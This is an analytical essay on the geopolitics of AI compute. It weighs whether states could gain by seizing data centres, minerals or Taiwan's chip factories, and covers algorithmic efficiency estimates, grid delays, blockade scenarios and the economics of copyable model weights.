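A state short of chips can also try to get by with fewer. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched GPT-4 in late 2024 with a model that cost roughly a tenth as much to train, thanks to better algorithms and newer chips. IAPS argues that such savings don't make compute less valuable, because developers use them to train larger models and serve more customers. Training compute has kept growing since then, which is good evidence for that view.

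Researchers measure these savings as the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year. Ho and colleagues put it at 6, with estimates ranging from 1 (no saving) to 50. Anson Ho, the lead author, later gave a personal best guess of 10 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He added that the answer might change from day to day.

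A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a mortal danger, reached higher estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach each of a series of ability levels. The required compute fell by a factor of 16 per year at the median level and about 60 in a weighted average. The researcher's overall expectation is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One level, with few models behind it, gave a factor of almost 30,000, and a critic in the post's discussion took such results as a sign that the method was unreliable. The same critic still forecast that the compute needed to reach one benchmark score would fall about thirteenfold in a year.

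Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using combinations of designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, instead of comparing published models. Over those six years, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better designs by a factor of 3.7, but together they cut it by a factor of only 1.57 a year. The experiments covered only pre-training, at a tiny scale and with fairly easy tests, so the annual figure is probably too low for frontier models.

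The table compares these estimates for a state whose largest training run uses a twenty-fifth of the frontier's compute and never grows. It shows how soon the state could reach an ability after the frontier does.

| Estimate | Yearly saving | Wait | Wait across the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 7 years | 6 to 8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 22 months | 10 months to never |
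| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | 10× | 17 months | 10 months to 4.6 years |
| MIRI | 20× | 13 months | 7 months to 4.6 years |

The rows measure slightly different things. The MIRI estimate is about catching up, which is easier than leading because a follower knows the goal is achievable and can train on the output of leading models. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, also allows for the possibility that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they create new ones. A government that is content with last year's best model has much less reason to seize chips than one that insists on having the current best.

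Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the compute saved by better algorithms may itself depend on scale, which would make matters harder for a state with few chips. They trained small networks using the LSTM, an older design, and the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they estimate that all the innovations since 2012 cut compute needs 3,360-fold at the frontier, but perhaps only 20-fold for someone training at around 10^16 operations. The move to transformers and the Hoffmann correction account for 88% of the frontier gain on a logarithmic scale.

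If they are right, a small developer gains less from each new method and may overlook the best ones because they look unremarkable in small experiments. Cutting off a country's chips would then slow its progress in algorithms as well as hardware. Anson Ho takes the result seriously but objects that it extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, which would instead favour the state with few chips.

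### Land, and the queue for the grid

A gigawatt data centre needs only a few square kilometres, about as much as a large farm. At five square kilometres per gigawatt, the 100 gigawatts of data centres that Epoch AI expects by 2030 would cover 500 square kilometres, less than the area of Singapore. Solar or wind farms to power them would need far more land, but they don't have to be nearby.

Land is also a minor part of the cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America research that puts computing equipment at about 80% of the cost of setting up a data centre, and this equipment costs much the same everywhere. Buildings, cooling, electrical systems and everything else make up the remaining 20%.

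What developers lack is electricity in the right place soon enough. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years and compared ten countries. For an American site worth about $10 billion over its life, they estimate the following losses:

| Change | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One year's delay | $550 million |
| Electricity at double the price | $441 million |
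| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan | $172 million |

The site would take in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A year's delay would cost less than a full year of that revenue, which is over $2 billion, because most of the income would arrive later instead of being lost. Electricity comes to under 5% of revenue in the model's baseline, so it matters less than people expect.

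A data centre takes an average of about 22 months to go from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates (not counting any delay from the Iran war), 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Waits for grid connections cause much of the difference. Large electrical transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. Some companies burn gas on site to avoid waiting for a connection, but GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of turbines, says it has sold out through 2028. In West London, data centres helped use up so much grid capacity that some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037 for a connection, according to Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*.

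A conqueror can't solve these shortages by seizing land. An empty plain in a neighbouring country has no transformers, and the fighting will probably have damaged any existing grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modelled a long war around the Emirates, assuming a year's delay, more expensive construction and annual war insurance at 1% of the capital cost, and the country fell from first place to sixth. That estimate is for private investors in a country under threat. An occupier would face the same shortages, and fewer suppliers would be willing to deliver.

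The model has limits. Advocates of a compute coalition among democracies built it, mainly from public data, and left China out of its ten countries. A government racing a rival also cares about more than financial returns. But delay is worse for such a government, because its rival's training compute may grow fivefold during a year's delay.

### Ore without a refinery

Chips, magnets and power equipment need materials such as gallium and rare earths. Ore is usually easier to secure than the processing that turns it into usable materials. Australia, Canada and the United States have major reserves of many of these minerals, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note, while China dominates the processing. Newspaper maps of "critical minerals" can therefore overstate the strategic value of the land that contains them.

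Capturing a mine is of little use without the means to process its ore. Most gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite, the ore of aluminium, so an army that captured a bauxite mine would get no gallium unless it also had a refinery equipped to extract it. Rare earths are hard to separate from one another, and doing so requires chemical plants, experienced staff and a tolerance for toxic waste. Whoever conquered a deposit would have to send the ore to China or spend years building a plant, which could just as well process ore bought from Australia.

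AI seems to be one more argument for people who already wanted the United States to acquire Greenland, rather than the reason they want it. President Donald Trump has argued for acquiring the island mainly on grounds of national security, and some of his allies have also talked about its minerals. An interest in minerals would be weak evidence of an AI motive, because the same materials go into missiles, cars and wind turbines. Greenland also has little of the refining capacity needed to make its ore useful.

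### A captured data centre

In an unusually favorable case, a state would capture a site like Colossus 2 on the day it is the largest in the world, with all 1.5 million H100-equivalents working and uninterrupted power.

If frontier training compute grows by a factor g each year, the site's share of it after t years is 1/g^t. With fivefold growth, that share falls to a fifth after one year, a tenth after about 17 months and a twenty-fifth after two years. If growth slows to 2.5-fold, in line with chip sales, the share takes about 30 months to fall to a tenth. Plans for single sites suggest a rate nearer the slower one, since Colossus 2 would still have 40% of Hyperion's capacity in January 2028. But developers can combine several sites for one training run, so the largest site isn't a complete measure of the frontier.

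A state that captures a data center also has to maintain it. Operators normally replace chips and servers every three to six years. The state would have less usable computing capacity if, for example, a tenth of the working chips failed each year and sanctions kept out replacements, or if all the chips worked but it could supply only half the power.

| Share of frontier compute | Fivefold growth | 2.5-fold growth |
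|---|---|---|
| After 1 year, everything works | 20% | 40% |
| After 1 year, a tenth of chips lost | 18% | 36% |
| After 1 year, half the power | 10% | 20% |
| After 2 years, everything works | 4% | 16% |
| After 2 years, a tenth of chips lost each year | 3% | 13% |
| After 2 years, half the power | 2% | 8% |

Chip failures set back a captor of AI chips much less than other people's acquisition of new chips does. Power shortages also matter more than chip failures. If chips fail during a power shortage, the captor is no worse off than with the shortage alone, because the chips left idle can serve as spares. Missing transformers, pumps or network switches could do more damage than failed chips, since the lack of one such part can stop thousands of chips at once.

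More efficient algorithms don't improve the captor's position relative to the leaders. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold in a year, then a year after the capture, the captor could use a sixth of the site to train a model that would have needed the whole site on the day of capture. But the leaders would have the same methods and five times the hardware, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, they would also get more out of those methods.

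However, a captor's AI capability would fall behind more slowly than its compute. After 17 months, the captured site would be only a tenth of frontier scale. By Ho and colleagues' measure, a captor with methods as good as the leaders' would then be only about eight months behind, though it couldn't stay in the lead with a single captured site. A captor that mainly wants to run models for its police, army or factories loses even less, because the site can do at least as much work as before, and more with better software.

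Most governments have better options than seizing a data center, such as renting one, as Anthropic does at Colossus 2. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. At the revenue assumed in the Carnegie model, a site the size of Colossus 2 would earn nearly $30 billion a year, so renting it would cost roughly that much. That is expensive, but a tenant can move to newer chips later and doesn't have to fight anyone. A captor would struggle to collect the same rent, since few foreign companies would trust an occupying army with their data.

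Building a gigawatt site takes about two years. The builder gets newer equipment by waiting, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. The builder also gains a continuing supply of chips, which matters more than any one building. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the AI chips it makes for Google, which is more computing power than all of Colossus 2 has.

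The comparison changes for a state that export controls have shut out of the market. It may be unable to rent or buy computing power at any price, and can smuggle in only a limited amount. Capturing 1.5 million H100-equivalents could then be a large addition, even if they were out of date in two years. The state wouldn't need to hold the territory either. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of a data centre's cost, so a captor with spare electricity at home could remove the servers and ship them back, much as the Soviet Union took machinery from Germany after 1945. The owner's best defence would be to wreck the servers before leaving, which takes far less time than packing them.

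## The chip supply chain and the value of capturing Taiwan's factories

A captured chip factory would be more valuable than a captured data centre if it kept making new chips, because the chips in a data centre soon become outdated. Most of the best chip factories are in Taiwan, which is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast at the nearest point and which the Chinese government regards as its own territory. The factories' value to a conqueror would depend on the other companies that contribute to a chip, most of which are elsewhere.

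### From design software to server

Engineers use specialised software to turn a description of what an AI chip should do into a layout of tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of this software. The layout has to follow the rules of one factory's process, so moving a chip designed for TSMC to another manufacturer requires a long redesign. Nvidia designs most AI chips but owns no chip factories.

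TSMC builds the chip in layers on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. For each layer, a lithography machine prints a pattern, and other machines add material, etch it away or check for defects. The finest patterns need ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. In these, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, turning the tin into a hot gas that gives off light of a very short wavelength. Mirrors guide this light to the wafer. A wafer goes through a thousand or more steps in about three months. The factory also uses up chemicals, light-sensitive coatings and gases such as helium, which ran short in 2026.

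The finished processor needs fast access to data, which it gets from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside it. Advanced packaging joins the memory and processor on a shared base, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the packages into servers.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected market shares for most of these steps. The table's last column adds rough estimates of how long other firms would take to replace most of a lost supply, if they had enough money and the rest of the chain still worked.

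| Step | Main suppliers | Share | Date of figure | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 74% (three firms) | 2025 | 5 years or more |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | 86% | 2025 | 2 to 4 years |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | Current | 10 years or more |
| All factory equipment | Five firms, including ASML | 70% | 2025 | 3 to 10 years |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms | 90% | 2025 | 2 to 4 years |
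| Raw gallium | Chinese refineries | 99% | 2025 | 1 to 3 years |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | 92% (Taiwan) | 2021 or earlier | 4 to 5 years |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 57% (largest firm) | 2025 | 2 to 4 years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 2025 | 1 to 3 years |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | No comparable figure | | Up to 1 year |

Taiwan's 92% share of leading-edge fabrication is the best-known figure in the table and also the oldest. Akimitsu takes it from a 2021 report, published before TSMC's Arizona factory had made any chips. Taiwan must now make a smaller share of the chips that counted as leading-edge then. But TSMC makes its newest generation in volume only in Taiwan, so 92% may still be about right for the newest chips.

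The replacement time for fabrication is the most certain of the estimates because TSMC has published plans. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* reports that the company has applied for a tax break on a possible factory in Texas, where construction would start in 2027, production in 2031 and full operation in 2032. The estimate for EUV machines is much less certain. ASML needed about two decades to turn the idea into a reliable product. A second company would know that the idea works, but it would also have to find suppliers for the mirrors and lasers.

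Skilled people may take as long to replace as machines. Philip Wong, a Stanford professor and formerly TSMC's chief scientist, looked up where his former doctoral students work. All of them had learned to make a working device from blank silicon, but only 17% had jobs at companies that make chips, according to The Business Times' *Why Trump's tech dreams are quietly crumbling*. One professor's students are a small sample.

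Akimitsu compares steps in the supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Shares of 57%, 22% and 21%, roughly those of the three HBM makers, give 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. AI model development scores only about 1,150, measured by usage, while advanced packaging scores 8,100 and gallium 9,804.

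A supplier that dominates a market can't always charge what it likes. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ times that percentage. Suppose gallium were 0.1% of the cost of a chip. A tenfold price rise would then make the chip less than 1% more expensive, but without any gallium the chip might not be made at all. Akimitsu concludes that the danger in such minerals is losing the supply. Controlling this kind of chokepoint helps a country deny supplies to others but is a bad way to make money, so it is a poor reason for conquest. But fabrication accounts for much more of a chip's cost, and a conqueror who could run TSMC's factories might earn a great deal from them.

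An army that occupied all of Taiwan would hold the leading-edge factories, most of the advanced packaging, some server assembly and a few memory plants owned by the American firm Micron. It would not hold ASML, the design software companies, Nvidia or the Korean memory makers, which are all in the United States or countries allied with it.

### What China can already make

China is strong at the start of the chain. Besides gallium, it produces 87% of the world's silicon metal and 79% of its tungsten, according to Akimitsu. It is weak in the middle, which includes chipmaking machines and the most advanced factories.

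Export controls keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, so the country's leading chipmaker, SMIC, prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older machines. That takes longer and ruins more chips. Hart (2026), in *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race*, puts SMIC's best stable process one to two generations behind TSMC's. This estimate comes from a minor trade site, so it is only a rough guide, and it leaves out production volume, where the gap is far larger.

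The gap may not last. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that China spends as much on its chip industry every year as the United States committed in its entire 2022 CHIPS Act. Press reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype of an EUV machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but hadn't yet made working chips. ASML's history shows that a prototype can be many years away from a machine that runs day and night in a factory.

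### A leading-edge fab after an invasion

In the best case for China, its troops capture one of TSMC's newest fabs with the building undamaged, the machines switched on and the wafers still inside.

An invader could not count on capturing the fabs in working order. Fabs need steady electricity, very pure water and air almost free of dust, and their lithography machines work to tolerances of a few billionths of a metre. A failed substation or a broken water main would stop production even if no shell hit the building, and would probably ruin the wafers in the machines at that moment. Taiwanese staff could also wreck the important machines in an afternoon.

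A conqueror would also need the fabs' staff. Some engineers would flee before the fighting, but most would probably have to stay. Fear and wages might get them back to work, as they did with workers in occupied France. Even so, the difficulty of supervising skilled workers, which Brooks describes, would be acute in a fab because small mistakes can ruin the chips.

If a captured factory's new crew were only slightly worse than the old one at every step, it could still produce almost no working chips. Suppose a chip has to survive 1,000 steps, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The share of good chips is then p^1,000. If each step works 99.99% of the time, about 90% of the chips are good. At 99.9%, the share drops to 37%, and at 99.5% it is below 1%. Real defects don't follow this model exactly, and engineers can sometimes rework a faulty layer.

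If the factories were captured, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States would almost certainly forbid deliveries, ending the foreign support that TSMC's former chairman described. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC had a way to disable EUV machines remotely. A captor might cut the network cables in time to prevent this, but it would still need spare parts, software updates and somebody who could align the machines' mirrors.

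It is unclear how long a fab could run on its stored supplies. Some chemicals spoil quickly, while certain spare parts might last for months. The fab could run only until the first of these supplies ran out, unless China could make an equally pure substitute.

According to Tom's Hardware, a typical factory module for the newest chips processes about 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of Nvidia's H100. If every wafer carries AI chips of that size and half of them work, the module produces about 140,000 working chips a week.

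| The fab keeps running for | H100-sized chips finished | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 140,000 | 9% |
| 4 weeks | 550,000 | 38% |
| 13 weeks | 1.8 million | 122% |

TSMC has several modules, so the total could be higher, but the assumptions are very generous. Many wafers carry phone processors, and weekly output would fall as machines broke down. Each AI chip also needs at least five stacks of HBM, so 1.8 million chips would need 9 million stacks, mostly from Korean companies that would have stopped selling. Without that memory, nobody could use the captured processors for AI.

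The captor would also need new designs. It could keep printing chips whose masks, the glass plates that carry the patterns, were already at the factory, but Nvidia and Apple would send no new designs. Huawei and other Chinese companies have their own, but they would have to adapt them to TSMC's process using Chinese software and the help of TSMC's engineers. That could take a year or two, and the factory might have stopped running by then.

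An attacker would realistically gain the finished chips in Taiwan's warehouses, perhaps some weeks of further production, and machines and documents to study. Chinese engineers could learn a lot by taking apart an EUV machine, and any TSMC staff who cooperated could teach them more. China could probably also restart some older factories, which depend less on foreign machines, but it already makes many such chips at home.

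The captured factories would be worth more to China if it had first developed its own lithography machines, chemicals and software, because it could then repair and supply the factories itself. But by then China would also be well on the way to building leading-edge fabs on the mainland, so it would need the captured ones less.

### What TSMC is moving to America

TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in the United States, including $100 billion that it added in July 2026, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). Hart counts ten planned factories and two packaging plants in Arizona.

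Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer generation, but the numbers no longer measure any real part of the chip. TSMC's first Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre chips and has begun to earn a profit, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The second factory is scheduled to receive equipment in late 2026 and should begin volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027. The third is scheduled to receive equipment in September 2027.

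TSMC has made 2-nanometre chips in volume in Taiwan since late 2025 and plans the next full generation, called A14, for 2028. It hasn't committed to building the Texas factory, which would start making 2-nanometre or possibly newer chips in 2031. Tom's Hardware points out that the factory would open at least one generation behind. Output will grow in Taiwan as well as in the United States. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that 13 leading-edge and packaging plants were in progress in Taiwan, compared with five or six overseas.

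Taiwan's government wants TSMC's factories abroad to stay behind those at home. An earlier policy, known as N-1, let TSMC use a process abroad only if it was at least one generation behind its best one in Taiwan, according to *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* in Tom's Hardware. Officials have since moved towards N-2, a gap of two generations. That could mean a lag of two or four years, depending on how officials count generations, according to the article.

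Taiwan's limit on the technology TSMC can use abroad depends on how officials count chip generations. Taiwan News reported that Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy minister, told legislators that if TSMC were making 1.4-nanometre chips in Taiwan, it could use only 1.6-nanometre technology abroad. The 3-nanometre factory in Arizona seems to fit a two-generation rule in 2027 only if officials count A16, an improved version of the 2-nanometre process due that year, as a separate generation. After TSMC's announcement in July 2026, the government again promised to keep the company's most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026), but such a flexible rule leaves room for American pressure.

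Chip factories are also easier to move abroad than the knowledge needed to run them. Elon Musk plans a huge chip plant in Texas called Terafab and has discussed a role for TSMC. Musk wanted his own companies to operate the plant, but TSMC's C.C. Wei said "the fab has got to be run by TSMC", according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. If the research and the most experienced engineers remain in Taiwan, the American factories could keep running for a while without them but would struggle to produce the next generation of chips.

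### Does China need Taiwan's chips?

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from invasion. People use the phrase for two separate arguments. One is that China depends on the industry and would hesitate to destroy it. The other is that the United States also depends on it and would fight to protect it.

China's dependence on Taiwan's chips used to be a strong argument against attacking the island. In 2021 China imported more than $100 billion worth of them, which went into phones, cars and computers that Chinese factories exported. Export controls have since removed much of that dependence for the most advanced AI chips. TSMC can no longer make leading-edge chips for China's largest technology companies, so those companies would lose little if TSMC's newest factories stopped.

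In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions to older chips. Chipmakers must now presume that any chip with enough transistors, made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better, is a controlled AI chip unless an approved designer attests that it isn't. Designers headquartered in China can no longer rebut the presumption without special approval, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). Chips made with processes of that age are common in phones, televisions and cars. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC has held back several shipments, to Chinese and other customers, while it checks them against the rule. TSMC hasn't confirmed the report, and the rule is still open for comment.

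Taiwan also plans to tighten its controls on chip exports to China. Its economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told Bloomberg that the government will add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled goods, which would make unauthorised shipments to China a crime, but he gave no date. These steps may slow Chinese AI, but they also give Beijing less to lose if TSMC's factories stop producing.

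China would still suffer from the war itself. The Stimson Center (2025), an American think tank, argues that an invasion would probably disrupt shipping in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, draw resources away from an economy that already has problems, and risk international sanctions. These harms might well deter Beijing, but they would be much the same if Taiwan made no chips.

Moving factories to America hardly changes China's incentive to avoid a war over Taiwan, because that incentive depends on how much China can buy from Taiwan. If anything, the US government can more easily keep chips made in Arizona from Chinese customers.

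### Would the United States fight for them?

Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2026 that Taiwan is an "indispensable" partner and that the United States needs it to win the AI competition with China. According to China Money Network, the State Department responded by praising Taiwan as America's fourth-largest trading partner and welcoming TSMC's investment. In January 2026, the two governments had signed a joint statement on economic security and on Pax Silica, an American initiative for secure chip supply chains. The initiative has 25 signatories, and the United States lists Taiwan separately as a "non-signatory participant".

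Taiwan's chip factories give the United States a better reason to threaten intervention before an invasion than to intervene after one begins. US intelligence agencies expect a conflict between Washington and Beijing over Taiwan to cause major disruption to American access to trade and chip technology, according to The Washington Times (2026). That gives Washington a reason to prevent a war, but once an invasion has started, sending the US Navy won't keep the factories running and may add to the damage. Washington might still fight to keep the machines and engineers out of Chinese hands, or for reasons unrelated to chips, such as its credibility with Japan and other allies.

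Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, objects even to the threat. He says guarding TSMC's factories can't justify American intervention against a nuclear-armed China that cares more about the outcome. He also worries that TSMC's spending in the United States could look like a large bribe, meant to secure protection for Taiwan by giving Americans an economic interest in the island.

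Most people expect relocation to have the opposite effect, because a country that can make its own chips has less need to defend Taiwan's. Which effect is larger depends on how independent the American factories become. As long as they rely on Taiwan for research, engineers and new processes, spending more in Arizona increases the American investment that a war could ruin. If they could develop the next generation of chips on their own, both Goldstein's worry and the shield would fade. Taiwan's N-2 rule makes sense as an attempt to delay that independence.

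### Whose AI would suffer more

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because China is building its own chip industry while the West depends on Taiwan. They write that an invasion could even give China a decisive advantage in AI. If they are right, Taiwan's factories could give China a reason to invade instead of deterring it. China could gain from the loss of the factories without ever using them, and its motive would be to deny them to the West rather than to seize them.

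The argument is convincing about the direction of the effect, since American companies buy most of what TSMC's best factories produce. It is less convincing about the speed, because the West would keep the chips it already has.

If the world's AI computing capacity is 100 units, the United States has 75 and China has 15, as in 2025. If yearly chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the latest year's sales make up about 60% of installed capacity, or 60 units. At 1 to 4% of that, the range the Carnegie study used, China would produce 0.6 to 2.4 units a year. In one hypothetical case, an invasion ends all deliveries to the United States, and China makes up the missing 60 units from its own factories.

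| Chinese production | Time to match the American stock |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 25 to 100 years |
| Doubles every year | 4 to 6 years |
| Triples every year | 2.5 to 4 years |

The table overstates China's position by assuming that Chinese chips are equal to American ones and that the invasion does no harm to China's own suppliers. It also overstates the United States' position by leaving out the American chips that would fail over those years. An invasion would also cut China off from the Nvidia chips it still imports or smuggles, because TSMC makes them.

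China would therefore need several years of very rapid growth to overtake the United States, even if America got no new chips. Replacement fabs would take about as long to build, so the threat is real. The outcome would depend on how much Intel, Samsung and TSMC's American factories could produce in the meantime.

Moving chip production out of Taiwan weakens this argument more than any other about Taiwan's chips. If a third of America's new AI chips came from American factories, losing Taiwan would slow American AI but wouldn't stop it. But the chips also need packaging, and TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging. American factories that had to send their wafers to Taiwan for packaging would still depend on Taiwan. The packaging plants in Arizona may therefore do as much for American security as the next chip factory.

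If Beijing wanted to exploit the West's dependence on Taiwanese chips, it would have to act before the American factories were ready. That would give it a preventive motive, although no public evidence suggests that it is planning around TSMC's building schedule.

### Threatening to wreck the factories

The best-known plan for using the factories as a deterrent is the "broken nest" proposal, which Jared McKinney and Peter Harris set out in 2021 in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. They suggested making Taiwan's threat to destroy TSMC believable with an automatic mechanism that would start once an invasion was confirmed.

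If a captured fab would stop working anyway, blowing it up would deprive the conqueror of little more. It would have some value in keeping Chinese engineers from studying the machines, but disabling a few dozen important machines would do that with less destruction.

The proposal also aims to punish China by cutting off its chips, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that losing Taiwan's factories would hurt the West more than China. If they are right, destroying the factories would achieve part of Beijing's aim. McKinney and Harris wrote when Chinese companies could buy much more from TSMC. The American government, which the plan was meant to help, has weakened the threat with five years of export controls.

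The threat to destroy the factories could also alarm Taiwan's voters, who might wonder whether allies who plan to destroy their largest company's plants intend to defend them. If Taiwan defeated the invasion after the factories had been destroyed, it would still have lost its main industry.

### What Beijing wants

All of these arguments depend on chips weighing heavily in Beijing's decision. The People's Republic had claimed Taiwan for almost forty years before TSMC existed, and it describes unification as necessary for "national rejuvenation" by 2049. According to Focus Taiwan, US intelligence agencies expect Chinese leaders to consider their army's readiness, Taiwan's politics and whether America would intervene. Matthew Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, has questioned the silicon shield, arguing that Beijing doesn't always act in ways that look rational to people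 in democracies.

If this is right, chips can decide whether Beijing goes to war only when its other expected gains and losses are nearly equal. Suppose Beijing values unification at 1,000 points, has a 40% chance of winning, and expects to lose 600 points in a war whoever wins. The expected gain is 400, less than the loss, so it doesn't attack. If it believes the captured fabs are worth another 50, the expected gain rises to 420, which is still too low. If its chance of winning rises to 65%, the expected gain from unification alone is 650, and war becomes attractive. Losing another 50 points from the chip trade would then make it indifferent. The numbers are invented, but Beijing would have to misjudge the military balance badly before the factories mattered more.

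In March 2026, US intelligence agencies said that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, have no fixed timetable for unification, and would prefer to achieve it without force (Reuters, 2026). A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. The two statements are compatible because China can prepare for a war without having decided to start one.

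Chinese officials recognise that a landing would be "extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure", according to an assessment quoted by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Intelligence*. Taiwan's defence ministry also judged in 2026 that China's ability to land on the island was still inadequate. An analyst in Focus Taiwan's *New report shows PLA prioritizing joint island-landing capabilities* expects China to complete the programmes meant to fix this between 2030 and 2035. TSMC's Texas factory would reach full operation in 2032 if it is built on schedule. Capturing Taiwan's chip factories may therefore be a weaker reason to invade by the time China is ready than it is today.

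### A blockade leaves the factories standing

The intelligence agencies' public judgement is about an invasion, but China has other military options, as the Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, points out. One is a blockade, in which Chinese ships and aircraft would stop some or all traffic to and from Taiwan without landing troops. According to the Taipei Times, the Pentagon's December 2025 report discussed a blockade but did not assess what would determine whether it succeeded.

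A blockade would avoid the worst problems of a captured fab. The cleanrooms would not be shelled, the engineers would stay in their jobs, and ASML's technicians could return once the blockade ended. But Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores only about two weeks' worth of natural gas, which generates a large part of its electricity. The government would soon have to choose between supplying power to the fabs and supplying it to everyone else. Stocks of chemicals and spare parts would also run down. Finished chips are light enough to leave by air, so China would have to stop aircraft as well as ships to block all chip exports.

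With a blockade, China could control whether Taiwan's chip factories operate, without capturing them. It could stop the supply of chips to America for a month, then offer to restore it in return for concessions such as an end to export controls or political talks with Taipei. If it instead captured factories that no longer worked, it would have nothing comparable to offer. A blockade therefore suits a government that wants concessions, or wants to slow a rival's AI development, better than one that wants the chips for itself.

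The threat to wreck TSMC is also much less credible against a blockade. Taiwan would be very unlikely to destroy its largest industry because some cargo ships had turned back, and China could tighten the blockade so gradually that no single day's events seemed to justify it. The United States would have similar trouble deciding when to use force.

A blockade could still cost the world economy up to $2.5 trillion, according to a US government analysis. China would bear part of that cost because much of its own trade passes through the same waters, and it would also risk the blockade escalating. Factories in Arizona would help the United States hold out longer if they had their own chip packaging and could manage without regular help from Taiwan.

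## Models, algorithms and data as goods that can be copied

China could use a blockade to keep chips from leaving Taiwan, but a blockade would not stop anyone from copying a model's weights. If states can copy the most valuable part of an AI system, they have less reason to fight over AI. They could still have reason to fight over equipment, because a copied model is worth little without equipment to run it, and having the model makes that equipment more valuable.

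### A second factory without a second design

Romer explains the economics with the example of a company that makes hard disks. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive. The company then builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year, which together hold 2 million megabytes. (Romer's published totals are a million times larger, apparently because of a units error.) To double its output, the company needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design.

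If the engineers had spent 20,000 hours instead, they could have designed a 30-megabyte drive for the same factory to make. With twice the design work, two factories and 200 workers, the company would make 200,000 of the better drives, which would hold 6 million megabytes in total, so doubling every input would triple its output.

Output can be written as F(A, X), where A stands for ideas and X for everything physical, including people. Doubling the physical inputs alone doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). Doubling both ideas and physical inputs more than doubles output, so F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X), a property economists call increasing returns.

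Increasing returns make it hard for companies to recover what they spend on ideas. If competition pushed the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, revenue would cover the factory and the workers but not the engineers who designed it. Companies therefore invest in designs only if they can keep competitors from copying them for a while, through patents, secrecy or copy protection. Romer's growth theory is about such goods, which are non-rival but partly excludable. The weights of a closed AI model are an example.

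In AI, A includes the weights and the training methods, while X includes chips, power and staff. Twice as many chips running the same model can answer twice as many questions. A better model improves the answers on every chip, so it is worth most to whoever has the most chips. Suppose the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 15, and both adopt a published method that makes each unit 20% more productive. The American total rises to the equivalent of 90 units and the Chinese total to 18, so the gap grows from 60 to 72.

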